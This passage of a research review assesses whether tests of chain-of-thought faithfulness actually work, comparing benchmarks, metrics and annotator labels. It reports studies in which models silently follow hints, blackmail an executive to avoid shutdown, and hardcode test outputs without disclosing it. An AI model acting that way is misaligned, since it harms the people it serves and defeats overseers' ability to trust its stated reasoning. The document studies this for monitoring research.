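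Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP can reveal the inconsistency of weak models like GPT-2, which some other tests label faithful. GPT-2's CC-SHAP score for chains of thought supports this on e-SNLI, where it was 0.00, but not on ComVE, where it was 0.35, by far the highest of the 11 models. CC-SHAP would work even less well on a model that gave the same answer to every prompt, because no prompt token would affect the answer and the measured contributions would be nothing but estimation errors.

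The steered model also has a real counterpart in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose 40 exam questions on which a professor's hint at a wrong answer made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to give that answer. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, added longer and longer openings of that chain of thought, and had the model continue from each opening 100 times.

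The model gave the suggested answer more often as it received more of the text. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they begin to recheck their work, and the word appeared 30% less often when the hint was in the prompt. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and regard it as genuine but biased. They chose questions and texts that showed the effect, so their result shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

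The closest evidence for the quick solver and the written calculator comes from Cox and colleagues, who recorded models' internal states just before the models began to reason. They used a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from those states. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC was between 0.988 and 1.000 on Anachronisms but only 0.688 to 0.878 on Logical Deduction, where reasoning also improved accuracy most. For example, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on Logical Deduction rose from 65.4% to 89.6% with reasoning.

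On Anachronisms, then, the models usually had something like an answer before they wrote, but the text that followed was not necessarily accurate. When Cox and colleagues pushed a model's internal state towards "yes" on a question about sports, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and based its answer on that. In other cases, the model stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token, including the answer, so it may have influenced some answers directly rather than through an earlier decision. Still, a model that has already settled on an answer can then write either an accurate account or an invented one, and both would fail the Early Answering test.

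Li and colleagues found another such conflict in real models. They scored whether the text states the answer when the model internally settles on it, and this score tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more. Reasoning can therefore be most useful where it is a poor record of when the model settled on its answer.

### How a test can mismeasure its own property

**Unfamiliar text.** A model may change its answer because the edited text looks strange, not because it has lost its reasoning. The largest effect of replacing reasoning with dots in the experiment by Cox and colleagues seems to be an example. On the sports task, Gemma 2 9B answered 89.0% of questions correctly with reasoning and 77.8% when told to answer directly. Even if reasoning had corrected every one of the 22.2% it got wrong when answering directly, removing the reasoning should have changed at most 22.2 / 89.0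 = 25% of its correct answers. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed 52% of them. Random variation in a sample of 50 would rarely produce a gap that large.

About half of the changes therefore seem to come from the format. For the direct answers, Cox and colleagues gave the model examples without reasoning, so it had a pattern to follow. For the dots, its examples presumably all included full reasoning.

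**Edits that the model repairs or ignores.** A model that is confident of the right answer should ignore a planted mistake, as Cox and colleagues point out, but it then fails the Adding Mistakes test. The result also depends on where the edit comes from. Macar and colleagues gave four reasoning models a scenario in which a company plans to shut the model down and the model can blackmail an executive. They inserted sentences into the models' reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back.

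Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains of thought had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. Handwritten sentences left the nearby text unaffected in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own sentences. The corruption tests mostly use text from a helper model, so they may understate how much a model depends on its reasoning.

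Models can also restore a step that a researcher has deleted. When Macar and colleagues replaced a sentence only once and measured the effect, every type of sentence looked about equally important. When they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text, sentences that formulated a plan mattered most, and sentences in which the model said it wanted to survive had almost no effect. Early Answering avoids this problem because the model has to answer at once, but in Adding Mistakes the model continues writing and can correct the error.

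Editing a model's reasoning can make that reasoning look more necessary than it is if the edited text is unfamiliar to the model, or less necessary if the model repairs the edit. These errors run in opposite directions, so no single correction would fix both.

The early-answering score depends on how much the model writes after it has settled on an answer. Suppose a model needs two sentences of reasoning, and the share of answers that match the final one is 0.4 with no sentences, 0.7 with one and 1.0 with both. The score, which is the area over the curve (AOC), is 0.30. If the model adds two sentences of checking that never change the answer, the shares become 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, and the score falls to 0.15, although the model depends on its first two sentences exactly as before. Redundant steps like these seem to be common, since they made up 58.0% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues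 detected between a model's internal state and its text.

Answer-choice bias, a preference for one answer letter, lowers a model's score on tests that require the answer to change, such as Early Answering, and raises its score on tests that require the answer to stay the same, such as Paraphrasing. This bias alone can therefore lead the two tests to opposite verdicts. Bentham and colleagues proposed a correction, but it covers neither test.

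**Pass-or-fail scoring.** Two yes-or-no tests with different pass rates cannot correlate perfectly, even if they agree as closely as those rates allow. If their pass rates are p and q, with p smaller than q, the highest possible correlation is

√[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))].

On e-SNLI, Mistral-7B passed Early Answering 4% of the time and Filler Tokens 25% of the time. If every explanation that passed Early Answering had also passed Filler Tokens, the correlation would still have been only 0.35. Two tests can therefore agree closely about which explanations depend most on the reasoning even when their pass-or-fail results correlate only weakly.

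Sampling noise can make a model appear to use its reasoning when it doesn't. Suppose a model ignores its reasoning and picks the first of two options 70% of the time. Two independent answers will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If a researcher samples one answer before editing the reasoning and one after, the answer will appear to depend on the reasoning in 42% of cases. Sampling two answers without an edit would measure this noise. Comparing the probabilities of the options, which Lanham and colleagues recorded, avoids it.

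### A ranking that came out backwards

Jia and colleagues found that their own measures conflicted when they compared two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. They added a hint to GPQA science questions and kept only the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. By this criterion, Qwen was faithful in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek in 54.3%. Jia and colleagues then checked whether measures that do not use these judgments would also rank Qwen higher.

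Their measure of sufficiency is the reference model's uncertainty about the answer after it reads the reasoning. To measure necessity, they block the answer's access to the reasoning inside the model and record how far the probabilities of the possible answers move:

KL-Nec = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a larger value should mean that the model relied more on its reasoning.

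The gradient measures leave everything in place. For each token t, they calculate gₜ, which is how strongly a tiny change in the token's internal representation would affect the model's loss on its answer. They then compare the share of this sensitivity that belongs to the reasoning with the share that belongs to the prompt:

Grad-Nec = Σ(t in C) gₜ / Σ(all t) gₜ, Grad-DE = Σ(t in P) gₜ / Σ(all t) gₜ.

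A faithful model should have a high Grad-Nec and a low Grad-DE (direct effect). Qwen did better than DeepSeek on both, and its reasoning also left the reference model less uncertain. But Qwen scored significantly lower on KL-Nec, the measure based on removing the reasoning. KL-Nec therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, and Jia and colleagues conclude that it is biased and unreliable on its own.

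That conclusion assumes that the model that acknowledges hints more often also needs its reasoning more. The criterion measures disclosure and KL-Nec is meant to measure necessity, so they need not agree. The hint also stays in the prompt when the reasoning is blocked, so a model can still follow it.

Suppose one model gives the hinted option a probability of 0.99 with its reasoning and 0.90 without it, on a question with two options. Its KL-Nec is about 0.07. Another model gives the option 0.99 with its reasoning but only 0.50 without it, for a KL-Nec of about 0.64. The first model may write only that the professor chose B and that it will do the same. That would fully disclose the hint, but the model's answer would hardly depend on the written reasoning, so its lower KL-Nec would be correct.

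The measure also has faults. Blocking attention puts the model in a state it did not encounter in training. Divergences are also unreliable when a model is nearly certain. If the model is sure of its answer with the reasoning, KL-Nec is about 4.6 when the answer's probability without the reasoning is 0.01, and about 9.2 when it is 0.0001. The answer would change in both cases, but the score doubles. Jia and colleagues found a related problem in KL-DE, which blocks the answer's access to the prompt instead. In a model they had trained to repair code, KL-DE rose and fell with the model's certainty and did not seem to track its use of shortcuts.

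For models whose weights are not public, a version of KL-Nec runs the text through an open model instead. This version shows whether the open model relied on the reasoning, but the original model may have used it differently.

The success of the other measures is weak evidence in their favour, because with only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of ranking them correctly. Grad-Nec and Grad-DE are shares of the same total, so when one is high the other is usually low, and they hardly count as two successes. Both also depend on the length of the reasoning, so one model could score higher on Grad-Nec only because it writes more. For example, if every token has the same sensitivity and the prompt has 100 tokens, 300 tokens of reasoning give a Grad-Nec of 0.75 and 900 tokens give 0.90, ignoring the answer's own tokens.

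Jia and colleagues provide better evidence by training the same model in several ways. In the code-repair task, the models learned to pass the visible tests by hardcoding the expected outputs. After ordinary training, they almost never revealed this in their reasoning. Three of four modified training methods made them reveal it much more often, and the same three lowered Grad-DE. But these methods were designed to weaken the prompt's direct influence, so some change in Grad-DE was to be expected. Disclosure and Grad-Nec also ranked the methods somewhat differently, because the method with the most stable disclosure did not have the highest Grad-Nec.

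Hint disclosure has some independent support as a sign of unfaithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* compared several ways of deliberately producing unfaithful reasoning. Only probes trained on hint-induced examples generalized to reasoning that annotators had marked as unfaithful, and only for some models and data sources. Hint disclosure is therefore a reasonable criterion for some kinds of unfaithfulness, but not for necessity, so the two-model comparison cannot show that KL-Nec failed. A fairer check of KL-Nec would use questions that a model demonstrably cannot answer without its reasoning.

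### What better measurement could settle

A low correlation between two tests does not by itself reveal whether they measure different things or measure the same thing badly. A standard formula from the theory of testing relates the two possibilities:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the tests' reliabilities, meaning how well each test correlates with itself when someone repeats it.

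Wang and colleagues compared their causal score with older measures, using Llama 3.1 8B on LogiQA. The correlation was about 0.10 with tests that edit the text and 0.25 with FUR. They take these low values to confirm that their score captures something the others miss. That may be true, but noise in the measures would also lower the correlations. If their score and FUR each had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.50. With reliabilities of 0.9, the true correlation would be only 0.28. These corrections are approximate because the study used rank correlations. Running each test twice on the same questions would help show how much noise contributes to the low values.

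The same doubt applies to the judges in hint tests. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate is 39%, 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on the study and the classifier. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) attributes such gaps to differences in the construct being measured, not to measurement error. This is plausible where one classifier accepts any mention of the hint and another requires an admission that the hint affected the answer. It does not explain the many false acknowledgements that Zaman and Srivastava's judge model reported. A clear definition and a sample of human labels could correct that judge, but they would not settle which definition of acknowledgement is right.

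Repeated runs, shuffled options, more natural edits and probability-based scores could therefore remove much of the disagreement, especially between tests of the same property. But the quick solver would still fail Early Answering, and the steered model would still fail the hint test. A model that follows misleading reasoning could also still reach its answers without its own reasoning.

Falcon-40b's contradictory results on e-SNLI seem to arise mostly because the tests measure different properties. Its explanations passed Early Answering and Filler Tokens 1% of the time and Adding Mistakes 3% of the time, so its answers hardly responded to its reasoning. Unlike GPT-2, it was not fixed on one answer. It passed the hint test only 6% of the time, so a hint in the prompt changed nearly all of its answers. An answer that follows the prompt directly can ignore the written reasoning and still draw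 on roughly the same prompt words as that reasoning does. This would produce a low Early Answering score and a comparatively high CC-SHAP score, which matches Falcon-40b's results.

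## Has any test been shown to tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones?

A test of faithfulness should give faithful explanations higher scores than unfaithful ones. Researchers can't directly check which explanations are faithful, but they can sometimes build pairs in which one explanation ought to be more faithful than the other, then count how often a test scores that one higher.

### Comparing pairs of explanations

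Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced this check for feature attribution, the scoring of input words by importance. The metrics for judging such explanations contradicted one another. On one film review, one metric ranked the explanation from a method called LIME as the best of four, and another metric ranked it as the worst. To find out which metrics to trust, they defined a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks a pair correctly:

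D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v).

Here u ≻ v means that explanation u is more faithful than explanation v, and u ≻_F v means that metric F gives u the better score. A perfect metric has a diagnosticity of 1, and one that scores at random without ties has a diagnosticity of 0.5.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge a paradox in this definition. To build the pairs, they need to know which explanation is more faithful, which is what the metrics are supposed to measure. They settled for pairs that are very likely to be in the right order. Each pair combined an explanation from an established attribution method, which examines the model's behaviour, with a list of random numbers. If a share w of the pairs is in the wrong order, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most w. For example, with 5% of the pairs reversed, a metric with a true diagnosticity of 0.75 would score between 0.71 and 0.76.

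On average, the two best metrics ranked 74% to 77% of the pairs correctly for two small text classifiers. One measures how far the model's probability moves when the important words are removed, and the other measures how far it moves when only those words are kept. A cruder metric, which only records whether deleting the top word changes the answer, ranked 8% to 10% correctly. Deleting one word rarely changes an answer, so this metric usually gave both explanations the same score, and ties counted as failures.

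A metric that can recognise random numbers may still fail to distinguish an accurate explanation from a convincing but made-up one, which is the harder problem with chains of thought.

### Same answer, different reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built pairs of explanations that both make sense. They call their measure causal diagnosticity.

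Their example starts from the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" They give one copy of a model the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy the false fact that London is. Both copies should now answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful if it comes from the first copy and unfaithful if it comes from the second.

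They then show the Berlin copy each explanation in turn and score both with the same test. Suppose the test is Early Answering, scored by how far the probability of "No" moves when they cut the explanation short. If the probability moves by 0.15 with the Berlin explanation and by 0.05 with the London explanation, the test has ranked the pair correctly. If it moves at least as far with the London explanation as with the Berlin one, the test has failed on that pair. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs that the test ranks correctly.

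They wrote four tasks of this kind:

- **Fact checking** uses questions like the one about Paris.
- **Analogy** has the model complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". The model can get to France because Paris is its capital, or only because Paris is a city there. The edits make the first reason false and leave the second true.
- **Object counting** might ask how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it is still two for a model that has learned that countertops are fruit and grapes are furniture.
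- **Multi-hop reasoning** changes one fact in a chain. If the question is whether the first James Bond actor was born near the Washington Monument, the answer is "No" whether Sean Connery was born in India or Germany.

These are the results for the chain-of-thought tests, with Qwen-2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second:

| Test | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
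| Early Answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

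Two other tests apply to explanations written after the answer. The word-insertion test scored 0.000 throughout, and simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer, never scored above 0.08. CC-SHAP's version for these explanations gave results close to those in the table.

Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, scoring above 0.5 in all eight settings and significantly so in five. But its best score was 0.609, so even in that setting it put about four pairs in ten in the wrong order. No test scored significantly above 0.5 on multi-hop reasoning. That task has only 200 questions, so a test would need to rank roughly 57% of the pairs correctly to reach significance, and a small real advantage could easily be missed.

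The results for Early Answering and Filler Tokens are harder to explain. On fact checking, both did well with Qwen and worse than chance with Gemma. Results also reversed between versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, with Filler Tokens scoring 0.824 for the base model and 0.299 for the official instruction-tuned version.

### How far can the benchmark be trusted?

In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava wrote the new fact into the prompt and told the model to use it, rather than changing what the model had stored in its weights. Most of the explanations were ready-made sentences, not written by the model.

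They repeated the tests on Qwen with each of these choices reversed. On fact checking, Early Answering's score fell from 0.752 to 0.484 when they edited the weights instead of the prompt, and to 0.504 when the model wrote its own explanations. Filler Tokens' score fell from 0.824 to 0.459 and 0.475, respectively. The two highest scores on fact checking therefore seem to depend on combining prompted facts with ready-made explanations, neither of which is present with real chains of thought.

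Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method makes little difference, because scores from the two methods correlate at 0.91 on fact checking. But the whole correlation comes from simulatability and word insertion, which score almost zero under both methods. Among the other six scores, the correlation is −0.37. Six scores are too few to show that their order reverses between methods, but they don't support the claim that it stays the same.

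If the edits worked, the faithful explanation should have lower perplexity than the unfaithful one, meaning that the edited model assigns it a higher probability. This was almost always true on fact checking, but it was true for fewer than half of the pairs on the analogy task, so the labels for that task are doubtful.

If half the labels in a task are wrong, every test will score about 0.5. If more than half are wrong, a good test will score below 0.5 and a bad one above it. The scores of 0.939 with Gemma and 0.318 with Qwen on this task are therefore not evidence for or against CC-SHAP.

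Perplexity is an imperfect check because a model may assign low perplexity to a sentence as common as "The capital of France is Paris" even after reading that the capital is elsewhere. Every pair in the task also contrasts a sentence about capitals with one about cities. A test that reacts to this difference in wording could score close to 0 or 1 without detecting faithfulness, which may be why CC-SHAP's scores are so extreme.

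Causal diagnosticity counts ties as failures, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for a pass-or-fail test. Suppose such a test passes a share p of all explanations regardless of their faithfulness. It ranks a pair correctly only when it passes the faithful explanation and fails the unfaithful one, which has a probability of p(1 − p), or at most 0.25.

On fact checking, Early Answering scored 0.030 as a pass-or-fail test and 0.752 when scored by the change in probability. Filler Tokens went from 0.008 to 0.824. Zaman and Srivastava take such gains as evidence that continuous scores are more diagnostic. Continuous scores do separate more pairs, but the size of the gain is misleading, because the 0.030 counts only the pairs the test ranked correctly and doesn't show how many it ranked backwards. If Early Answering ranked 1% of pairs backwards, it was right in three quarters of the pairs it decided,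 but if it ranked 9% backwards, it was right in only a quarter of them.

The word-insertion test's score of 0.000 seems to result from its design. The model answers before it explains, so the explanation can't affect whether an inserted word changes the answer. A ready-made explanation will also almost never contain the random adjective that was inserted. Both explanations in a pair therefore get the same result, which made a score of 0.000 almost inevitable.

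**What the pairs reward.** Some scores are so far below 0.5 that chance cannot explain them. On object counting, two tests moved in opposite directions as the instruction-tuned Qwen models grew:

| Model size (parameters) | Filler Tokens | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.330 | 0.741 |
| 32 billion | 0.195 | 0.847 |
| 72 billion | 0.084 | 0.936 |

Filler Tokens gives a high score when the answer's probability changes a lot after the edit, while Paraphrasing gives a high score when it changes little. The two columns would be consistent if the faithful explanation usually changed the probability less.

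The Filler Tokens test could plausibly rate an unfaithful explanation as more faithful than a faithful one, because it replaces the explanation with dots and treats a larger change in the answer as a sign of faithfulness. Suppose the prompt says that grapes are furniture. An explanation that repeats this gives the model no new information, so replacing it with dots barely affects the answer. An explanation that treats grapes as fruit contradicts the prompt and may change the answer, in which case replacing it with dots would let the answer change back.

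If this is right, the benchmark shows that Filler Tokens is a poor guide to whether an explanation matches the knowledge stored in the model, but not that the test fails to measure necessity. The edited models could answer without any explanation, so neither explanation in a pair was necessary.

### What can annotators know?

Researchers can use human labels instead of editing a model. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions covered logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine. Two specialists in language-model reasoning separately labelled each chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure and dropped any they could not settle.

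Their final agreement was between 0.81 and 0.97 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. This was after discussion, so it does not measure how often two people would choose the same label independently.

Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so they gave the annotators the question, the reasoning and the answer and had them look for visible signs of unfaithfulness. Some signs suggest post-hoc reasoning, such as reasoning that supports only the option finally chosen. Others suggest a broken chain of reasoning, such as a missing step or an unexplained change in conclusion.

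In one of their examples, the question is what "coma" originally stood for. The model writes that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep", concludes that it did not stand for anything, and correctly chooses that option. The annotators marked the reasoning as unfaithful because it supposedly overturned an earlier conclusion without explanation. The printed text contains no obvious reversal. Even if it did, a reader could not tell from the text whether the model had used those steps.

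Labels of this kind come closer to measuring whether the reasoning is coherent than whether it is faithful. They are still useful evidence, because a text that argues for one option and then selects another probably did not produce the answer. But a model that calculates a triangle's perimeter and a model that has memorized it would get the same label if they wrote the same derivation.

By this standard, Early Answering performed badly. Its kappa with the annotators averaged 0.06 across the published results for all 16 combinations of model and task, and was negative in seven of them. Adding Mistakes averaged 0.20. Its highest kappa was 0.54, for Llama on algebra, where each step usually depends on the one before. It did worst on biomedical questions, where a planted mistake may concern a fact that doesn't affect the answer.

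A language model that read the whole text and judged its faithfulness did much better, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.67 on logic and algebra. However, the judging instructions that Shen and colleagues print describe the same two kinds of unfaithfulness that the annotators looked for. The judge also read the same text as the annotators and had no more access to the model's internals than they did. It may therefore have applied their criteria without detecting what happened inside the model.

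### Reasoning behind right and wrong answers

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi reanalysed these annotations using a later release of the data, in which many labels had changed. Shen and colleagues had reported unfaithful reasoning for 185 of 790 correct answers. In the later release, annotators marked the reasoning as unfaithful for 107 of 789 correct answers. Wrong answers accompanied 69% of the unfaithful reasoning, up from 52%. Because the labels changed this much between releases, they provide weak support for precise estimates.

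Angdembay and colleagues examined a step-removal score that comes with the benchmark. It is a relative of Early Answering, but it deletes one step at a time and leaves the rest in place. For a chain of thought C with T steps and a final answer a, the score is

S = (1/T) Σᵢ |P(a | C) − P(a | C without step i)|.

A high score means the answer depends on many of the steps, which should be a sign of faithfulness. But on 633 texts from Llama and Qwen, the unfaithful texts tended to score higher. Faithful ones outscored them only 35% of the time (an AUC of 0.349).

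The average scores for each type of text show where this comes from:

| Answer | Label | Average step-removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Faithful | 0.230 |
| Correct | Unfaithful | 0.405 |
| Wrong | Faithful | 0.371 |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | 0.397 |

Faithful reasoning that leads to a correct answer scores lowest by a wide margin. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can recover the answer when one step is missing, while a model justifying an answer it could not have derived cannot. On this account, the score measures how much the answer depends on the text, and capable models look unfaithful because they don't need every step, which is also why the quick solver fails Early Answering.

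Among wrong answers, the step-removal score was no better or worse than guessing at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. The same was true of every other automatic signal tested, including the number of steps that lacked support from earlier ones. The confidence intervals are fairly wide, so small effects remain possible.

Much of the apparent detection of unfaithful reasoning in the full data could be detection of wrong answers. Labelling the reasoning unfaithful whenever the answer was wrong, and faithful otherwise, would give an AUC of 0.696. That is higher than any automatic signal achieved, even after Angdembay and colleagues reversed the step-removal score because it ranked explanations in the wrong direction. Only a GPT-4o-mini judge did better, at 0.782. It too did worse on wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.679 compared with 0.830 on correct ones.

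Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may have contributed to this pattern. If they could see that an answer was wrong, they may have been more suspicious of its reasoning.

### Do constructed examples resemble annotated ones?

Only 340 texts in the release are labeled unfaithful, so researchers who want more examples have to produce them. Angdembay and colleagues used probes of the models' internal activity to compare two ways of doing so.

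In the first construction, a model received the correct answer to a maths problem and instructions to write convincing steps leading to it. For comparison, the same model solved problems by itself. Probes could distinguish the two kinds of text in all seven models tested. But probes trained on the examples Llama wrote under these instructions did not detect the reasoning that annotators had marked as unfaithful. Averaged over the model's layers, their AUC was 0.431 for wrong answers and 0.557 for correct ones, and neither was significantly above chance.

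The other construction started with problems that the model had got wrong and added a line in which the user suggests the correct answer. It kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion, which gave 185 texts for Llama and 70 for Qwen. Llama's probes now reached an average AUC of 0.616 on annotated reasoning with wrong answers, a modest but statistically significant result. Probes given only the questions failed to transfer, so the difficulty of the questions probably doesn't explain the result.

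Qwen's probes transferred only weakly, and only when the hints came from logic questions. Llama's transferred only when the hints came from maths questions. Oddly, the probes significantly detected unfaithfulness only in reasoning that led to wrong answers, although the hinted texts all end in correct ones. Angdembay and colleagues do not know what these two groups of texts have in common.

The hint labels are uncertain as well. When asked the same questions again without a hint, Llama solved 59% of them, so many of the switches could have happened without the hint. Only 47 of the 185 questions remained unsolved after two further attempts, and the transfer result for that smaller set was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

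They conclude that instructed examples are a poor substitute for real unfaithful reasoning. That may be right, but some of the instructed examples could instead be mislabelled. A model that is told the perimeter is 30 cm may still use the Pythagorean theorem to justify that answer, and then accurately write down what it did. Its text would still count as unfaithful in the constructed set. The failure to transfer shows that the two sets of labels pick out different things, but it doesn't show which set is wrong.

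### Checking one measure against another

Each of these standards would itself need validating, and the obvious way is to compare it with another measure. That comparison can mislead. In the study by Angdembay and colleagues, one signal had a correlation of 0.87 with the step-removal score but did no better than chance against the human labels. If they had used the step-removal score as their reference, they would have judged the signal a success. The two-model comparison by Jia and colleagues had a similar weakness, because it used the disclosure of hints to judge measures of something else.

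The close agreement between Early Answering and Adding Mistakes doesn't validate either test, because both give higher scores to models that change their answers easily.

Training a model on a faithfulness metric raises the same problem. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) presents a method for training a model to do better on one faithfulness metric and then checking its scores on others. If only the trained metric improves, the model may have become better at that metric without becoming more faithful. A thesis that includes this work, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), cautions that gains on one metric may not carry over to others.

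One solution is to study a model whose reasoning process is known because someone built it in. Chan and colleagues proposed something similar for feature attribution. In a linear regression, anyone can see how much each input contributes, so other explanations can be compared with the correct one.

Checking a test would require a language model trained so that there is little doubt about how it reaches an answer. For instance, researchers could have a small model memorise the products of a thousand pairs of four-digit numbers and teach it to work out all other products in writing. They would first confirm that it cannot multiply new pairs without writing. They could also make a few of the memorised products slightly wrong. If the model's written steps lead to the right product but it answers with the wrong one it memorised, the answer must have come from memory. A good test should then score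 the explanations for new pairs higher than those for memorised pairs.

Such a model would let researchers measure how often a test passes unfaithful explanations and how often it fails faithful ones. Comparing two unproven tests can't measure this. Edited facts and hints provide only part of the knowledge needed. Researchers know what the model was told when they edit a fact, and they know one influence on its answer when they give it a hint, but they don't know the steps it took to reach the answer in either case.

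A habit that researchers train into a small model may leave different traces from one that emerges unintentionally in a large model, so a test that works on the first could fail on the second. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* raises this concern about existing studies with constructed ground truth, whose definitions of faithfulness are tied to particular tasks and constructions.

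### What has been validated?

No test has distinguished faithful from unfaithful chains of thought consistently across models and tasks. Paraphrasing has the broadest support from edited models, but only for short explanations and by a small margin. With Qwen, it scored above 0.5 on fact checking and object counting when the model wrote its own explanations (0.565 and 0.581), but just below 0.5 when Zaman and Srivastava edited the weights (0.478 and 0.487). Its score on multi-hop reasoning was significant with the 72-billion-parameter model (0.615), but not with smaller ones.

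The support for Paraphrasing does not extend to the annotated data. Shen and colleagues describe a version that may distort the meaning of a step, and they appear to count a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, whereas the original test counts it as a sign of unfaithfulness.

If we accept the annotators' labels, there is moderate evidence that Adding Mistakes works on algebra problems with Llama 3.1 8B. Judge models match those labels best. A newer detector that uses a model's internal activity also seems promising. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) reports that it scored about 0.74 and 0.75 on average on two models, while the strongest alternatives scored 0.64 and 0.66. Guessing would score 0.5. Four of the paper's five datasets come from *FaithCoT-Bench*, so the doubts about what those labels measure apply to these results too.

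CC-SHAP scored slightly above chance on fact checking with both models, at 0.559 and 0.598, but Qwen's figure dropped to 0.493 with edited weights. Shen and colleagues did not include it among their eleven methods. Neither benchmark covers FUR or the hint test, and many of the published figures on unfaithfulness come from the hint test. The models in both benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small. Hardly any of the evidence concerns models trained to reason at length, whose chains of thought people now most want to monitor.

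## Which test is more trustworthy under which conditions?

No test is known to be trustworthy under all conditions. The best choice depends on what the researcher wants to know, how hard the questions are for the model, what kind of model it is, and how much of the model the researcher can inspect. Experiments support some of these choices, while others rest only on arguments about how the tests work.

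### Matching the test to the question

The corruption tests are the right tests for checking whether an answer depends on the written reasoning. Early Answering and Filler Tokens show whether the model needs the reasoning text to reach its answer, and Adding Mistakes shows whether a mistake inserted into that text changes the answer. Adding Mistakes has the best experimental support for maths problems. It agreed moderately well with human annotators on algebra, though only for one small model.

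A result on one corruption test does not carry over to the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* trained three models to score higher on one test at a time. Training for a higher Adding Mistakes score lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and training method. Anyone who reports a corruption score should therefore say which test produced it.

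Hint tests show whether a model discloses an influence the researcher already knows about, and their failures are more informative than their passes. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open …*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, presents the logic as a proof by contradiction. If the reasoning is faithful and does not mention the hint, removing the hint should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer changes, the reasoning left out something that mattered. A pass proves less, because a model that mentions the hint may have used it differently from how it describes.

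This argument requires that the hint caused the change, which is hard to show for a single response. In the post's example, a model chooses B 30% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. The hint therefore caused about half of the B answers, but nobody can tell which half. Sampling many answers with and without the hint gives a usable estimate of the hint's effect. It also showed that, in three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, hints had a clear enough effect on only 16% to 24% of questions in two datasets and 3% to 5% in a third.

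FUR is the natural choice for testing whether the model's stored knowledge matches its stated steps on factual questions. It is difficult to apply reliably to maths and code, according to *Investigating the Interplay*, because numbers and operators appear everywhere. Training a model not to produce "169" in the triangle problem would not remove its knowledge of Pythagoras' theorem, and it might disturb unrelated sums. Even for factual questions, the case for FUR rests mostly on argument, because neither benchmark that compared tests with constructed or human labels included it.

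CC-SHAP measures whether the answer and the explanation draw on the same parts of the prompt, and there is little reason to use it for anything else. Because its scores are stable between runs, it might help reveal that two versions of a model behave differently, but it would not show which version was more faithful.

### When the model can answer without reasoning

A low early-answering score on an easy question shows only that the reasoning text was unnecessary, not that it was false. Researchers should therefore ask every question once without reasoning and report results separately for the questions the model gets right that way. On questions where reasoning changes the answer, the model automatically passes at the cut that removes all of its text, so the later cuts and Adding Mistakes are more informative.

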